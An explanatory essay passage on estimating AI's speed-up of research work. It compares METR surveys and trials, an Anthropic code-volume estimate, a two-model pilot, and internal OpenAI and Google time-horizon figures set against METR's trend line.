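Surveys avoid the problem of asking people to give up AI, though the first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning how much the work is worth to the person, their team or their managers. Speed can increase much more than value when AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing. For example, someone who builds a dashboard in ten minutes instead of four hours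 is 24 times faster at that task, but the dashboard may add little value if they would otherwise have skipped it.

### Counting code at Anthropic

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the speed-up from how much code people at Anthropic produce. By the second quarter of 2026 they were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard formula from economics:

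speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the speed-up is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa found that the answer stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other research work.

The more doubtful assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the estimated speed-up falls to about two. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

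Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone speed up researchers' labour by about 2.5 times, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Research also needs computing power, and under Ryan Greenblatt's weighting of the two, a labour speed-up of 2.8 times makes research as a whole only about 1.8 times faster. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by well under a factor of two.

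### Comparing two models instead

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of a new method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All participants had eight hours of active work to make the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further) run as fast as possible.

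Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison is between two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. It also covers only one task, with a clear numerical goal, the kind agents do best. The times count only people's active work, so they may leave out time spent waiting for an agent.

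The figure of 1.8 may also make the difference in results look larger than it was. In this kind of task, improvements usually take longer to find as the work goes on, so a script only slightly faster than the other group's best could represent several hours of work. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

If handing over real work is this much harder, horizons measured on real work should be shorter than those on METR's graph. Naam argued on 21 November 2026 that they are far shorter, using internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. Naam compared the companies' figures with METR time horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

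At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models of 1 September, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

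METR has not measured an 80% horizon near 26.7 hours, and its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam's criticism is therefore strongest against people who extend the graph and treat the result as a forecast about jobs. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and working to close it. One day earlier, Kinniment and colleagues had published METR's results on tasks that call for judgment. Models did worse on these than on coding.

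Naam's main source was OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how the company's researchers use agents. The first two rows below show the success rates that The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives for research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The last two rows are rough estimates made by drawing METR's kind of curve through those two rates, treating each group as if all its tasks were of middling length.

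| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, so OpenAI's figures support Naam on the current gap. They also support the claim that the 80% horizon grew very slowly. But the implied 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's November estimate of 3.6 months, but faster than the long-run trend. So whether real-world progress looks slow depends heavily on the success rate one chooses.

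The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so these numbers may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The numbers could also understate the agents' progress if researchers started delegating harder work as the agents improved.

### How much of the gap is real?

METR's November trend line puts the best public models' 50% horizon at about 35 hours in mid-October, roughly 16 times the 2 hours 15 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Some of that difference may arise because OpenAI's task lengths are for its own researchers, who know their projects well, while METR's are for newcomers. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, then 2 hours 15 minutes of an insider's work would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, and the two figures might be nearly consistent.

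The same adjustment would stretch an 80% horizon of 12 minutes to between one hour and 3 hours 40 minutes, still far below 26.7 hours. As Naam's critics objected, some of the remaining gap could come from requests that nobody could have completed. METR checks that its tasks are possible, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there or find data that doesn't exist. If 10% of requests were impossible, the agent would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that would shorten the 80% horizon by about 65%, but the 50% horizon by only about 30%.

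The tasks also vary widely in how well they suit agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). When a company pools such different kinds of work, its average success rate can stay below 80% even on short tasks. A team that used agents only for checks on training runs would see a much longer time horizon.

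Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Some of the ratings came from Claude. The estimate suggests rapid change at Anthropic, but it can't be converted into a time horizon.

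OpenAI's unaided success rates also leave out much of the benefit of using an agent. In September, OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so counting those tasks more than doubles the number of successes. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work fails by the unaided measure, but it may still save its user most of the day.
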